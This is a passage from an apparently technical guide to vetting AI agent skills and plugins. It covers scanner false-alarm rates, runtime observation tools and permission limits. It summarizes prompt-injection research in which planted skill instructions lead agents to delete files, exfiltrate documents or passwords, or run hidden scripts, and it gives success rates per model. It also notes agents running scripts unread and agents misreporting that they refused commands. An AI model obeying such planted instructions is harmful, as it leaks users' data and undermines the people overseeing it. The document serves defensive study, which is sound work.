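| Truong-Le and colleagues | Complete skills, Qwen3 8B | 85% | 67% |

The samples also differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of each setting. But the two tests with the most similar setup gave similar results. Both scanned complete skills without a model, at the scanner's usual threshold. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim that a scanner "catches 95% of malicious skills" without knowing the input, the model and the threshold.

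Adding a language model to a scanner doesn't always reduce false alarms. Cisco's scanner flagged 40 of the 60 harmless skills when it used Qwen3 8B, a small model, and 33 when it used no model and counted every alert. The number of alerts isn't a reliable sign that a skill is malicious either. YARA, a widely used tool for pattern rules, raised an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one. In the same study, a larger system that also used evidence from running each skill flagged only 5 harmless skills and caught 85% of the malicious ones.

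### Disagreement between scanners

Running several scanners may not solve the problem, because they rarely flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* compares VirusTotal, a rule-based scanner and SkillSpector on 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

The scanners disagree partly because some flag skills more readily than others. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and VirusTotal 5,225. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the two would have agreed on only 16% of the skills that either flagged. VirusTotal and the rule-based scanner make a fairer comparison because the rule-based scanner flagged a similar number, 4,434. Both flagged 586 skills, about 6% of those that either flagged.

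The scanners also check for different things. ClawHub's automated review classified 206 skills as malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 skills it classified as suspicious rather than malicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. VirusTotal checks files for known malware, while SkillSpector mostly reports broad permissions, risky instructions and unclear descriptions.

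These figures can't show which scanner was right, because a language model produced ClawHub's verdicts after receiving the scanners' results, and the published labels include no human review. A majority vote would still be a bad rule, since it would clear four in five of the flagged skills, including any malicious ones that only one scanner could recognize.

### What a flag means when malicious skills are rare

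In the tests above, between about half and three-quarters of the skills were malicious. In public catalogues, malicious skills are much rarer, about 0.16% in the survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues. Suppose a catalogue has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, and SkillFortify performs as it did in the test by Wang and colleagues:

```
true flags     = 0.566 × 160     ≈ 91
false alarms   = 0.451 × 99,840  ≈ 45,000
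correct share  = 91 / 45,091     ≈ 1 in 500
```

In the benchmark itself, about four in five of SkillFortify's flags were correct. The scanner was the same in both cases, but the benchmark had more than three malicious skills for every harmless one.

The same calculation for two other scanners gives these approximate results:

| Scanner and study | True flags | False alarms | Correct flags | Malicious skills among those not flagged |
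|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify, Wang and colleagues | 91 | 45,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 800 |
| Cisco's scanner without a model, Wang and colleagues | 10 | 800 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 660 |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, Yang and colleagues | 149 | 6,300 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 8,400 |

Before any scan, 1 skill in 625 is malicious. A clean result from SkillFortify or Cisco's scanner in this setup hardly changes the chance that a skill is malicious, while a clean result from skill-vetter lowers it substantially. Even so, about 39 of every 40 skills that skill-vetter flags would be harmless.

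The calculation covers only deliberate malice, so some of the "false alarms" would be careless skills that someone ought to fix, such as those that print passwords. The 0.16% rate is also uncertain, but even if it were ten times as high, only about 1 in 50 of SkillFortify's flags would be correct.

NVIDIA states that SkillSpector's language-model stage raises the share of flags that are correct to about 87%. This is close to the figure Liu, Wang and colleagues measured for SkillScan in research that NVIDIA cites. They counted a flag as correct if the skill had any vulnerability, so the figure doesn't mean that 87% of the skills SkillSpector flags are malicious.

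### Why benchmark rates may not carry over

The calculation also assumes that a scanner will perform in a catalogue as it did in a test, and there is good evidence against this. In the test by Wang and colleagues, SkillSpector flagged 0.2% of harmless skills. In the reports Yang and colleagues collected on more than 84,000 ClawHub skills, it advised against installing 45.8%. Malicious skills can't explain the difference unless they are hundreds of times as common as the surveys suggest.

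VirusTotal's results also differed between datasets. It flagged 4 of the 4,000 harmless skills (0.1%) in *MalSkillBench*, but 7.75% of the skills in *ClawHub Security Signals*. The 4,000 were popular skills that had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal, so *MalSkillBench* probably understates VirusTotal's false positive rate.

A detector can also learn the style of a dataset instead of the signs of an attack. Wang and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on labeled skills. It flagged 9.4% of harmless skills from the collections used in training and 62.4% of those from other collections. On those other collections, SkillFortify flagged 49.9% of the harmless skills and only 25.3% of the malicious ones, so a flagged skill was more likely to be harmless than an unflagged one.

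Scanners can also miss a larger share of malicious skills when the material is unfamiliar. In the main test by Yang and colleagues, one version of skill-vetter missed 7% of malicious skills. On SkillSafetyBench, which they had kept out of their earlier analysis, the same version missed an average of 109 out of 154 (71%). They then added instructions to its prompt based on the errors they had found. The instructions reduced both misses and false alarms in many settings, but with Qwen3.6 on SkillSafetyBench, misses rose slightly, to 114.

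Duplicate skills and uncertain labels also make scanner test results less reliable. The 703 real skills labeled malicious in *MalSkillBench* included only 193 distinct skills, so a scanner that recognized one widely copied skill could get credit for many detections. Yang and colleagues confirmed 148 of the 193 as malicious.

None of these rates measures how well a scanner detects skills that an attacker has disguised to evade it, and recall is likely to be lower for those skills.

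### What scanners are good for

Scanners are still worth using because they are fast and inexpensive. In tests by Yang and colleagues, scanners without a language model took 0.05 to 25 seconds per skill. Those with one took 20 seconds to four and a half minutes and cost $0.0004 to $0.55 per skill, and the more expensive configurations were not more accurate. At those rates, scanning 100,000 skills would cost $40 to $55,000 in model fees. The operator of a catalogue that size could not afford to pay people to read every skill as often as the skills change.

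A catalogue's operators can use a scanner to choose which skills reviewers read first. In the example above, skill-vetter would flag about 6,400 of the 100,000 skills, including 149 of the 160 malicious ones. Reviewers who read only the flagged skills would have 94% fewer to read. Many of the unflagged skills would still need a second check, especially those that are widely installed or have access to sensitive accounts.

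Scanners are also useful for repeated checks. A rule-based scanner with the same rules and settings should produce the same findings for the same files, so a reviewer can run it after each update and look for new findings. It scans a file even if the description of a change sounds harmless. Scanners are also useful for detecting known malware, as VirusTotal's results on malware delivery show.

In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (2026), Alfred and Bob report running SkillSpector without a language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at Workloft, which runs a group of AI agents. These included four installed plugins and items from a plugin catalogue. SkillSpector gave 276 high or critical findings, not counting repeated hits on bundled libraries. None was malicious, and 269 were false alarms, some of them about security hooks that contained the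 patterns they were meant to block. The other seven were accurate, and four of those pointed to older skills that told an agent to read a credentials file directly. To keep repeated scans manageable, Workloft now gets alerts only about findings that nobody has reviewed.

### What a clean scan and a flagged scan justify

A clean scan means the tool found nothing serious enough to report in the files it examined. This justifies moving on to the rest of the review, but not skipping it. Cisco warns users that a scan without findings doesn't mean a skill is free of risk, and that human review "remains essential". The same applies to scans that directories run before listing a plugin.

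A clean scan also doesn't reduce what a plugin can reach. Both ClawHub skills that leaked contract details in the Outlook test had clean labels, so the reviewer would still need to examine the release-notes plugin's hook and chat connection. The record of a clean scan should include the plugin's version, the scanner's version and settings, any language model it used, and any files the scan left out.

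A flagged scan is reason for a reviewer to read the flagged lines and check whether the plugin's task explains them. If it doesn't, the reviewer should reject the plugin unless the publisher can justify the lines. A match with known malware is stronger evidence than a general warning about network access, so the reviewer should stop the installation until someone explains the match.

If nobody is available to read the code, a user who only wants a convenient plugin can reasonably treat a serious flag as a reason to choose another one. The flag is probably wrong, but the user loses little by passing over a harmless plugin. A directory can't apply the same rule to everything it lists, because at SkillFortify's rates it would reject almost half of all honest publishers and still list more than two in five of the malicious skills.

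## Tests that run a plugin under observation

A runtime test, unlike a scan, has an agent use the plugin and records what happens. Some researchers plant a harmful instruction in a skill and measure how often agents carry it out. Others test a skill of unknown quality to find out whether it does anything harmful, which is closer to a reviewer's job.

### How often agents carry out harmful instructions

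*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) planted harmful instructions in 23 skills and combined them with ordinary user tasks to make 202 test cases. Some instructions were obviously harmful, such as deleting the user's files, while others were harmful only in certain contexts. For example, sending a copy of each document to a backup server is fine if the organization runs the server, but leaks the documents if an attacker does. Each agent worked in an isolated container. A language model then read the agent's output, command history and remaining files, and counted an attack as successful if it found evidence that the agent had carried out the planted instruction.

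The table gives success rates for eight of the models, each run in its own company's client. The last column gives the rates when the agent's standing instructions included a rule against the action.

| Model | Obvious, one run | Obvious, at least once in five runs | Context-dependent, no rule | Context-dependent, with a rule against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
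| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% | 26.6% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% | 30.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% | 59.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% | 46.0% | 42.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% | 32.4% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% | 57.6% | 45.3% |

The five-run column covers fewer instructions and varies where each one appears in the skill, so it isn't strictly comparable with the first column. It still suggests that a reviewer who runs a skill once could miss an attack that a second or third run would reveal. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rates, but that may partly be because it left more work unfinished. In the context-dependent tests without a rule, it completed only 64.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5.

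A written rule helped some models much more than others, so an organization can't rely on such a rule to limit what an agent does. Opus 4.5 carried out only 1.4% of the planted instructions even when its standing instructions explicitly authorized the action, and Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the authorization made it more suspicious. Agents did more harm when the harmful action was in a bundled script instead of in `SKILL.md`, often because they ran the script without reading it.

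*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. The researchers took 471 commands from a library that security teams use to imitate attacks. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, which produced 2,826 skills. Each skill presented its command as a required setup step. The researchers then asked two agents to build a simple web app in a folder that contained one of the skills. The agents had 120 seconds and needed no approval to act. The attack succeeded in about 96% of runs on Gemini CLI (with gemini-3-flash) and in 72% to 74% on Qwen Code (with qwen3-coder-plus).

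"Success" here means that the agent said it would run the command or reported having run it. A separate check found evidence that the command had executed in only one of the 5,629 completed runs. Yang, Fu and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and a restrictive sandbox. That may be right, although they also write that 120 seconds was enough in trial runs for both agents to either start the command or decline it. The 96% therefore measures the agent's willingness to run the command, and the study can't show how often harm would have followed.

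The scores also depended heavily on which model judged the runs. Three small language models judged each run by majority vote, and for Qwen Code their separate estimates were 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%. The majority result seems reasonable, because one of the researchers labeled a sample without seeing the votes and those labels gave an estimate of 70.9%. But a reviewer who used a single model to read the logs could get a very different result.

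The agents explicitly recognized the danger in 2% of runs. In about half of the runs where Qwen Code didn't comply, it never mentioned the setup step. A run without harm can therefore mean that the agent overlooked the instruction, and it might follow the same instruction during another task.

### Newer models

Tests on newer models don't show a steady improvement. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) counted an attack as successful if it left lasting hostile content behind. In its skill tests with GPT-5.4, the success rate ranged from 0% to 53.3% depending on which agent program ran the model. In the program with the 0% rate, GPT-5.4 completed only 23.3% of the users' tasks, so the 0% rate is also weak evidence of caution. *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026) reports success rates of 62.6% to more than 85% for four agents on skills from Skill-Inject. It counted only attacks in which the agent also completed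 the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to look for a problem.

Vendors report much lower attack success rates when the hostile text is in material other than skills. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in a test by the security company Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives rates of about 3% to 4% for the GPT-5.6 models. These results are encouraging for plugins that read web pages or bug reports. They may not apply to skills, because a model is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill, whereas it can learn to ignore those in a web page.

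### Running a task with and without the skill

These rates describe agents, and a reviewer needs to know about one plugin. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, treat the review of a skill as a controlled experiment:

1. A language model works out what the advertised task requires, using the skill's description, the user's input and the organization's policy. The skill can't extend this list by requesting more access.
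2. SkillSentry searches the package for behavior that might go beyond the list. For each suspicion, it writes a test plan with the possible trigger and the evidence that would confirm the behavior. A separate check discards plans that the package's contents don't support.
3. It prepares two simulated environments. One contains only what the task needs. The other also contains a decoy, such as a fake password, that only the suspected behavior would use.
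4. An agent does the same task in each environment with and without the skill, which makes four runs.
5. SkillSentry discards every effect that also occurred without the skill.
6. It reports a violation only if a remaining effect was completed, the package's contents explain it and the task doesn't require it.

Suppose that `collect_changes.py` in the release-notes plugin also searched for passwords and sent them to an outside address. The four runs would look like this:

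| Environment | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| The project only | The agent lists the changes | The script lists the changes and finds no passwords |
| The project and a fake password | The agent lists the changes | The script lists the changes and sends out the fake password |

Only the run with both the skill and the decoy reveals the theft. The run with the decoy but no skill is still needed to show that the agent wouldn't have sent the password by itself.

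Li, Ying and colleagues compared SkillSentry with seven configurations of three scanners. The table includes four of those configurations. SkillTrustBench is a set of 5,520 samples from Tencent Zhuque Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. The times are averages for 200 of its skills.

| Tool | Recall, SkillTrustBench | False positive rate, SkillTrustBench | Recall, MalSkillBench | False positive rate, MalSkillBench | Seconds per skill |
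|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 96.1% | 4.2% | 94.7% | 2.3% | 119 |
| skill-vetter, in OpenClaw | 97.5% | 49.5% | 98.7% | 3.9% | 22 |
| Cisco's scanner, with a model | 97.0% | 53.7% | 96.2% | 38.8% | 51 |
| SkillSpector, with a model | 91.2% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 20.9% | 48 |
| Cisco's scanner, without a model | 79.1% | 30.5% | 44.7% | 13.1% | 4 |

SkillSentry's main advantage on these sets is fewer false alarms rather than more detections. On MalSkillBench, skill-vetter was faster and caught more malicious skills than SkillSentry, with only slightly more false alarms. SkillSentry did much better on four collections of skills that attackers had rewritten to hide the harm, catching 76% to 100% while skill-vetter caught at most 22%. SkillSentry's false positive rate on these collections was 0% to 18%.

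Running skills under observation, with no other check, caught very few malicious ones. When the researchers removed the step that reads the package for suspicious behavior, recall fell to 8% on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench, because ordinary tasks rarely met the conditions for an attack. The published percentages fit samples of only 25 malicious skills, so the test probably caught two on the first benchmark and one on the second. The drop in recall is still too large to be due to chance. A reviewer should therefore read the plugin first and then design runs to test whatever looked suspicious.

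For the 200 skills, SkillSentry's models read 37.5 million tokens (the units in which models process text), about 60 times as many as skill-vetter's. The results depend on which models are used. When one model created the tests and another judged them, the average score fell from about 94% to 74%. If 160 of 100,000 skills were malicious, as in the earlier example, a false positive rate of 4.15% would mean that only about 1 flag in 28 was correct. However, each flag comes with a record of what the skill did, so a reviewer could check it faster than a general warning about network access.

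One skill's documentation said the skill would ask for confirmation before deleting temporary files. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and didn't confirm the deletion, but the skill deleted them anyway. skill-vetter had relied on the documentation. The run proves that the safeguard was missing, but the cause could be careless programming, so the evidence doesn't establish SkillSentry's verdict of "malicious".

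### Recording what every program does

A reviewer can't get a complete record from the agent's own log. If the agent runs `collect_changes.py`, the log contains one command, but not the files the script opened or the addresses it contacted. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, instead record system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system when they open a file, start another program or connect to a network address. Their security test works as follows:

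1. A configuration file describes the environment, the agent and the network settings, so that others can repeat the run.
2. AgentSpy starts a small virtual machine with its own operating system and installs what the task needs.
3. It starts recording, and the agent does a real task with the skill.
4. It compares the system calls of the agent, and of every program the agent started, with a list of prohibitions.
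5. Each match produces an alert that names the rule and the program responsible.

The rules prohibit reading passwords and private keys, changing files outside the agent's work folder, running programs from untrusted places, gaining extra privileges, and contacting addresses the task doesn't need. The rules are fixed and involve no language model, so the same record always produces the same alerts. A reviewer can allow specific exceptions, such as the bug tracker's address for the release-notes plugin.

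Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy on five Skill-Inject attacks, with Codex running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They ran each task five times with the harmful instruction and five times without it, 50 runs in all. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18. It gave no false alarms in the other 32 runs. The researchers didn't test competing tools on these cases, so the test doesn't show whether AgentSpy is better than SkillSentry.

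All four misses involved one attack, which changed a setting in the agent's work folder. The change would do harm only if the agent later uploaded the project, so no prohibited action took place during the run. Comparing the folder before and after the task could have revealed the change.

Monitoring caused no statistically significant slowdown, but with ten runs per condition, the test could have detected only a large one. Across the three attack tasks that the researchers timed, the median run with monitoring took between 84 and 336 seconds, and the agent itself accounted for nearly all of that time.

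AgentSpy starts recording only after it has installed the task's dependencies. A reviewer should start earlier, because a plugin's packages can run code during installation. The researchers also turned off Codex's plugins, so their results don't show how well the method works on hooks. In principle, a recording of the whole machine would include a hook's actions, but rules that cover only the agent and the programs it starts could miss a hook that the client starts separately.

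### Letting an action finish or blocking it

A sandbox in daily use should block a harmful action to protect the user, but an observation environment should let the action finish in isolation so that the reviewer can see it and what follows. If a sandbox blocks a script from reading a private key during a review, the reviewer never learns where the script would have sent the key. In the study by Yang, Fu and colleagues, the restrictive sandbox meant that the researchers saw actions announced but not carried out.

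The reviewer has to make it safe for the action to finish. The virtual machine should contain no real files or credentials, and the reviewer should delete it after the test. Network requests should go to a simulated service or a test account, because isolating the machine doesn't protect a real account. If the release-notes plugin had a token for the team's real chat, a message sent during the test would reach the team.

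### What repeated clean runs can show

Suppose a plugin does something harmful with probability *p* each time it runs under certain conditions, and that the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ
```

In the AgentSpy experiment, the agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, or 72%. At that rate, a single run would be clean 28% of the time, but three runs would all be clean only about 2% of the time. A few repetitions are therefore enough to find a frequent problem. A rare one needs many more:

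| Clean runs in a row | Highest *p* that remains plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a plugin has a 3% chance of doing harm each time it runs, running it once a week gives about an 80% chance of harm at least once in a year.

The table applies only to the conditions tested. If a script did harm only on the last day of the month, a reviewer who saw a hundred clean runs on the tenth could put the risk on that date at no more than about 3%, but the risk on the last day could still be 100%. More runs under the same conditions wouldn't reveal the problem, so after a few repetitions it is usually better to change something, such as the date, the task or the files available.

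*SkillHarm* includes skills that seem harmless the first time but change their own files and do harm when the agent uses them again. These attacks succeeded in up to 69.3% of cases. A reviewer who starts every run from a fresh copy would miss them, so some tests should use the same installation several times.

The user's request can also affect whether an attack succeeds. Schmotz and colleagues found no significant difference when they varied the task and kept the skill and the instruction the same. But *Beyond the Payload* (2026), which tested hostile files in code repositories, found that attacks succeeded most often when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, in all four combinations of agent and model. It is safer to try several kinds of request than to rely on one.

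Models and clients change as well. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), attacks through tool servers succeeded 4.6% of the time in one agent framework and 24.1% in another, with largely the same models. Eight of the study's 18 model names had no date, so a later test using the same name might run an updated model. A remote server can also change after the review, or detect a test account and behave well only for it.

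Test accounts are also usually too tidy. A new bug tracker with three invented reports contains no hostile text from strangers, and its user may lack the administrator rights that a real user has. The reviewer should give the test account the same scopes as a real one, add fake private data, and plant a harmless instruction in a bug report, such as a request to include a certain word in the draft. If the word appears, text from a bug report can influence what the agent writes.

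### What to log

The reviewer should record at least the following, with the release-notes plugin as an example:

| Record | What to include | Expected | Needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Every file opened, changed or deleted, and a comparison of folders before and after | The project's history and a draft | A private key, or a change to `AGENTS.md` |
| Processes | Every program started, its arguments and what started it | Python and Git | A program still running after the session |
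| Network destinations | Every address contacted, by which program and how much it sent | The plugin's server and the model provider | Any address that `collect_changes.py` contacts |
| Tool calls | The tool, its arguments and its result | Reading bug reports and posting one draft | Private text in a search request |
| Account changes | The service's own activity log before and after | One message in the test channel | A new member, token or forwarding rule |

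The account's activity log is necessary because a remote server's actions don't appear in the machine's records.

Fake passwords should be different for every run, as *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) recommends. If one turns up somewhere unexpected, the reviewer knows which run leaked it. The log should also include the agent's statements, kept separate from its recorded actions. As Truong-Le and colleagues point out, an agent's report that it refused or skipped a command doesn't prove that nothing happened.

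Each entry should also include the date, the task, and the versions of the plugin, client and model. The result should be "violation", "no violation seen" or "inconclusive". A run is inconclusive if the agent never opened the skill, refused the whole task or ran out of time, or if the recording was incomplete. Inconclusive runs shouldn't count toward the clean runs in the table above, because a violation may have gone unrecorded or had no chance to occur.

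## Limiting a plugin's permissions

A review might find that the release-notes plugin can open private keys, contact any web address and post in every channel, although its task requires none of this. The team then needs limits that hold even if the model follows a hostile instruction. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle authorization rules, supports enforcing those rules in software wherever a program can check them, instead of relying on the model to refuse.

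### What each limit restrains

| Limit | What it restrains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File sandbox | The files that scripts and local servers inside it can use | Hooks that the client starts outside it, and remote servers |
| Network sandbox | The addresses those programs can contact | Data that leaves through an allowed address |
| Tool allowlist | Which tools the model can call | What the model puts in a call, and anything hooks do |
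| Narrower account scopes | What a server can do in an account | Local files, and harm within the scope |
| Separate credentials | How much one stolen or misused token opens | Harm within that one account |
| Confirmation | Tool calls that the client shows to the user | Hooks, and what a remote server does after the call |

A file sandbox should limit reading as well as writing. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents under a strict policy that made most system folders read-only but let programs read files everywhere. A script under that policy couldn't alter a private key outside its work folder, but it might be able to read the key and send it to an allowed address that accepts uploads.

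A sandbox on the user's machine does not limit a remote server, which has its own token. Permit.io, which sells authorization software, argues in *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization* that a fully isolated agent with a powerful GitHub token is still a powerful agent. The argument is correct, though it serves the company's interests. The article also points out that an agent can get access through command-line tools and browser sessions where the user has already signed in, so a reviewer has to look for those too.

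A list of commands the plugin may run is safer than a list of commands it may not run. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 forbidden-command lists from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass.

Tool allowlists give only coarse control over what a plugin can do. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined three agent frameworks that restrict which tools an agent has but by default don't check the values passed in each call. If an allowlist of this kind lets the release-notes plugin use the posting tool, it doesn't restrict which channel the plugin posts in. The team can set that limit in the chat service by adding the bot to only one channel.

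Account scopes have a similar weakness. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues explain in *PAuth* that a scope for transferring money covers any transfer, even if the user asked only to send $100 to Bob. They propose deriving the permission from the user's request instead. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request could lead to a broader permission than the user intended.

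Giving the plugin its own credentials is often the simplest improvement. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. A bot account that can only read one project and post in one channel would also limit what the plugin's hook could steal, since Claude Code gives hooks the plugin's secrets.

Permissions can also last longer than the step that needs them. *Lingering Authority* (2026) presents PORTICO, a program that grants a coding agent access to a file for one step, then withdraws it. An ordinary sandbox may keep the file accessible for the whole run.

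To find out which permissions a plugin needs, a reviewer can start with a record of what it used, such as AgentSpy's, but the plugin may have used access it didn't need. For the rules that coding agents follow, *Aletheia* (2026) tests whether a permission is needed by running the same task with every requested permission and then with that one removed. The instructions stay the same, so the agent can look for another way to finish. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission.

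### When an action exceeds the request

A permission that one request needs may be surplus for the next. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, which first appeared in May 2026, define over-privilege relative to the user's request. They consider actions that could matter for security, such as reading sensitive data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. In simplified notation, for an action *a* and a request *p*:

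```
Unnec(a, p)          = CorePres(a, p) and GoalSat(a, p)
OverPrivileged(a, p) = (not Auth(a, p)) or Unnec(a, p)
```

*Auth* is true if the request authorizes the action, including the data it uses, where it sends that data and its side effects. Wu and colleagues determine *Unnec* by comparing a normal run with one that leaves out the action. *CorePres* is true if the second run keeps the main steps and the side effects that the request requires. *GoalSat* is true if the second run's result still meets the user's goal, even if the wording differs.

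One of their examples is a skill called repo-assistant, which analyzes a code repository and can send its report to an outside address. The formula gives different results for the same action, sending the report:

| Request | Authorized? | Unnecessary? | Over-privileged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze the repository and synchronize the report | Yes | No | No |
| Summarize risky changes on this computer | No | Yes | Yes |

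A permanent rule allowing or blocking the outside address would therefore be wrong for one of these requests. The definition is also strict because of the "or" in the formula: an action the task requires still counts as over-privileged if the request doesn't authorize it. People rarely list every step they are willing to allow, so whether an action is authorized often depends on what the request implies.

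### How SkillScope works and what it found

SkillScope analyzes instructions and code together:

1. It turns each step in `SKILL.md` and each operation in the scripts into a node in a graph. Fixed rules and a language model extract the steps from the instructions, and a parser extracts the operations from the code. Links show the order of actions, how data moves and which instruction runs which script.
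2. A model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose. It keeps those that don't fit, and those that might be proper for some requests but not others.
3. For each path that leads to a suspicious action, a model writes a request that should trigger it and creates sample files if needed.
4. An agent carries out the request in isolation, once with the action and once without it. A model then judges whether the action was authorized and necessary.
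5. For each confirmed case, SkillScope adds a condition to `SKILL.md` stating when the agent may take the action. If the action is in a script, SkillScope also splits the script so that the agent can run only the part a request needs.

Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope on 200 skills that people had labeled, 100 of which had over-privileged actions. SkillScope flagged 95 of those 100 and 6 of the other 100. Cisco's scanner flagged 81 and 26 respectively, but it looks for dangers in general and wasn't built to compare actions with requests.

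In a survey of 68,312 skills from public catalogues, SkillScope found over-privileged actions in 6,590 (9.6%). A manual check of 300 of these suggested that about 94% of the findings were correct. The 9.6% rate is far higher than the estimates of deliberate malice because it includes careless design. Instructions caused the problem in 5,541 skills and code in 1,498, with 449 in both groups, so a reviewer who limits only the code would miss most cases.

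The SkillScope paper also reports that 7,033 of 16,743 generated requests triggered over-privileged actions, and concludes that the problem arises frequently under realistic requests. The number doesn't support this conclusion, because SkillScope generated requests only for paths that led to actions it had already flagged as possibly over-privileged. Ordinary requests may trigger such actions much less often.

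Adding conditions reduced over-privileged actions from 472 to 54. The agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks, compared with 144 (57.8%) when the researchers removed the actions instead. In tests with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae, the conditions reduced over-privileged actions by 86% to 90%.

These results are good evidence for restricting an action by request instead of deleting it. But the conditions are sentences that the agent's model has to follow, and some of the remaining cases occurred because the agent overlooked them. The paper reports no test of whether hostile text could cause the model to ignore a condition. Conditions can improve a carelessly written skill, but the team still needs a sandbox and narrow scopes in case the model doesn't follow them.

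### Choosing account scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, choose scopes by calculation. The agent submits the calls it plans to make, and MiniScope looks up which scopes permit each one in the service's documentation. It then solves this problem:

```
minimize   Σ cost(v) · x(v)
so that    at least one chosen scope permits each planned call
```

Here *x*(*v*) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope *v* and 0 otherwise. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have, and then checks every call. It keeps the account's real credentials away from the agent.

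Calculating which scopes a plugin needs is useful because scopes overlap and their names are a poor guide. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route in the hierarchy of scopes. Zhu and colleagues found that Outlook's `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't include everything in `Mail.Read`, although its name suggests that it does.

A December 2025 paper compared the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with those their tools needed, and found six connectors that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when its tools needed 32, and the extra operations included changing and deleting mail. The connectors may have changed since then, but a reviewer can make the same comparison.

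The smallest set of scopes isn't always the safest. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), about 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's online services, have more than one minimal set, compared with 3.2% for Google's services. A task's minimal sets always permit different operations. MiniScope would pick the one with the fewest operations, although a set that allows three kinds of reading may be safer than one that allows two kinds of deletion. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

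### Missing and surplus permissions

A limit that is too tight makes the task fail, while one that is too loose gives an attacker or a mistaken model more to misuse. Language models make both errors when they set the limits. Zhu and colleagues gave five models from 2024 and 2025 the same planned calls that MiniScope received. The three commercial models chose the same permissions as MiniScope for 70% to 83% of requests, and the two open models did so for 20% to 34%. In tasks that used several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many operations as MiniScope's, and Qwen3-30B's permitted 2.19 times as many. The commercial models rarely left out a needed scope, except in Outlook's mail and calendar.

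AuthBench tests the same ability with files. Its paper, *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, describes 120 terminal tasks for which people had reviewed the correct permissions. A model had to specify which files an agent should be able to read, change or run. Leading models often left out permissions a task needed while granting unused or sensitive ones for that same task, so making a model more cautious overall wouldn't fix its choices. More reasoning didn't help either, and made each model more consistent in its own kind of error.

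Splitting the decision into two steps worked better. The model first went through the task and listed everything it might need, then checked whether the task justified each item. Success on tasks involving sensitive files rose by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often for every model tested. A human reviewer can follow the same two steps.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) uses skills to teach a model what access to give its subagents. A skill often describes which tools and files each step requires. The researchers had a model turn skills into practice tasks with step-by-step procedures. An agent then carried out the tasks through subagents, giving each one only the access its step needed. The model that wrote the tasks also judged the 4,413 recorded runs, without seeing the procedures, and the 2,871 that passed became training examples.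 The researchers removed the procedures from these examples so that the trained model would have to work out the permissions from the task.

They tested the result on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing subagents. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the subagent needed:

| Model | Tasks completed | Precision, tools | Precision, files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before training | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% |
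| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after training | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 38.8% | 48.1% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after training | 45.0% | 57.3% | 43.9% |

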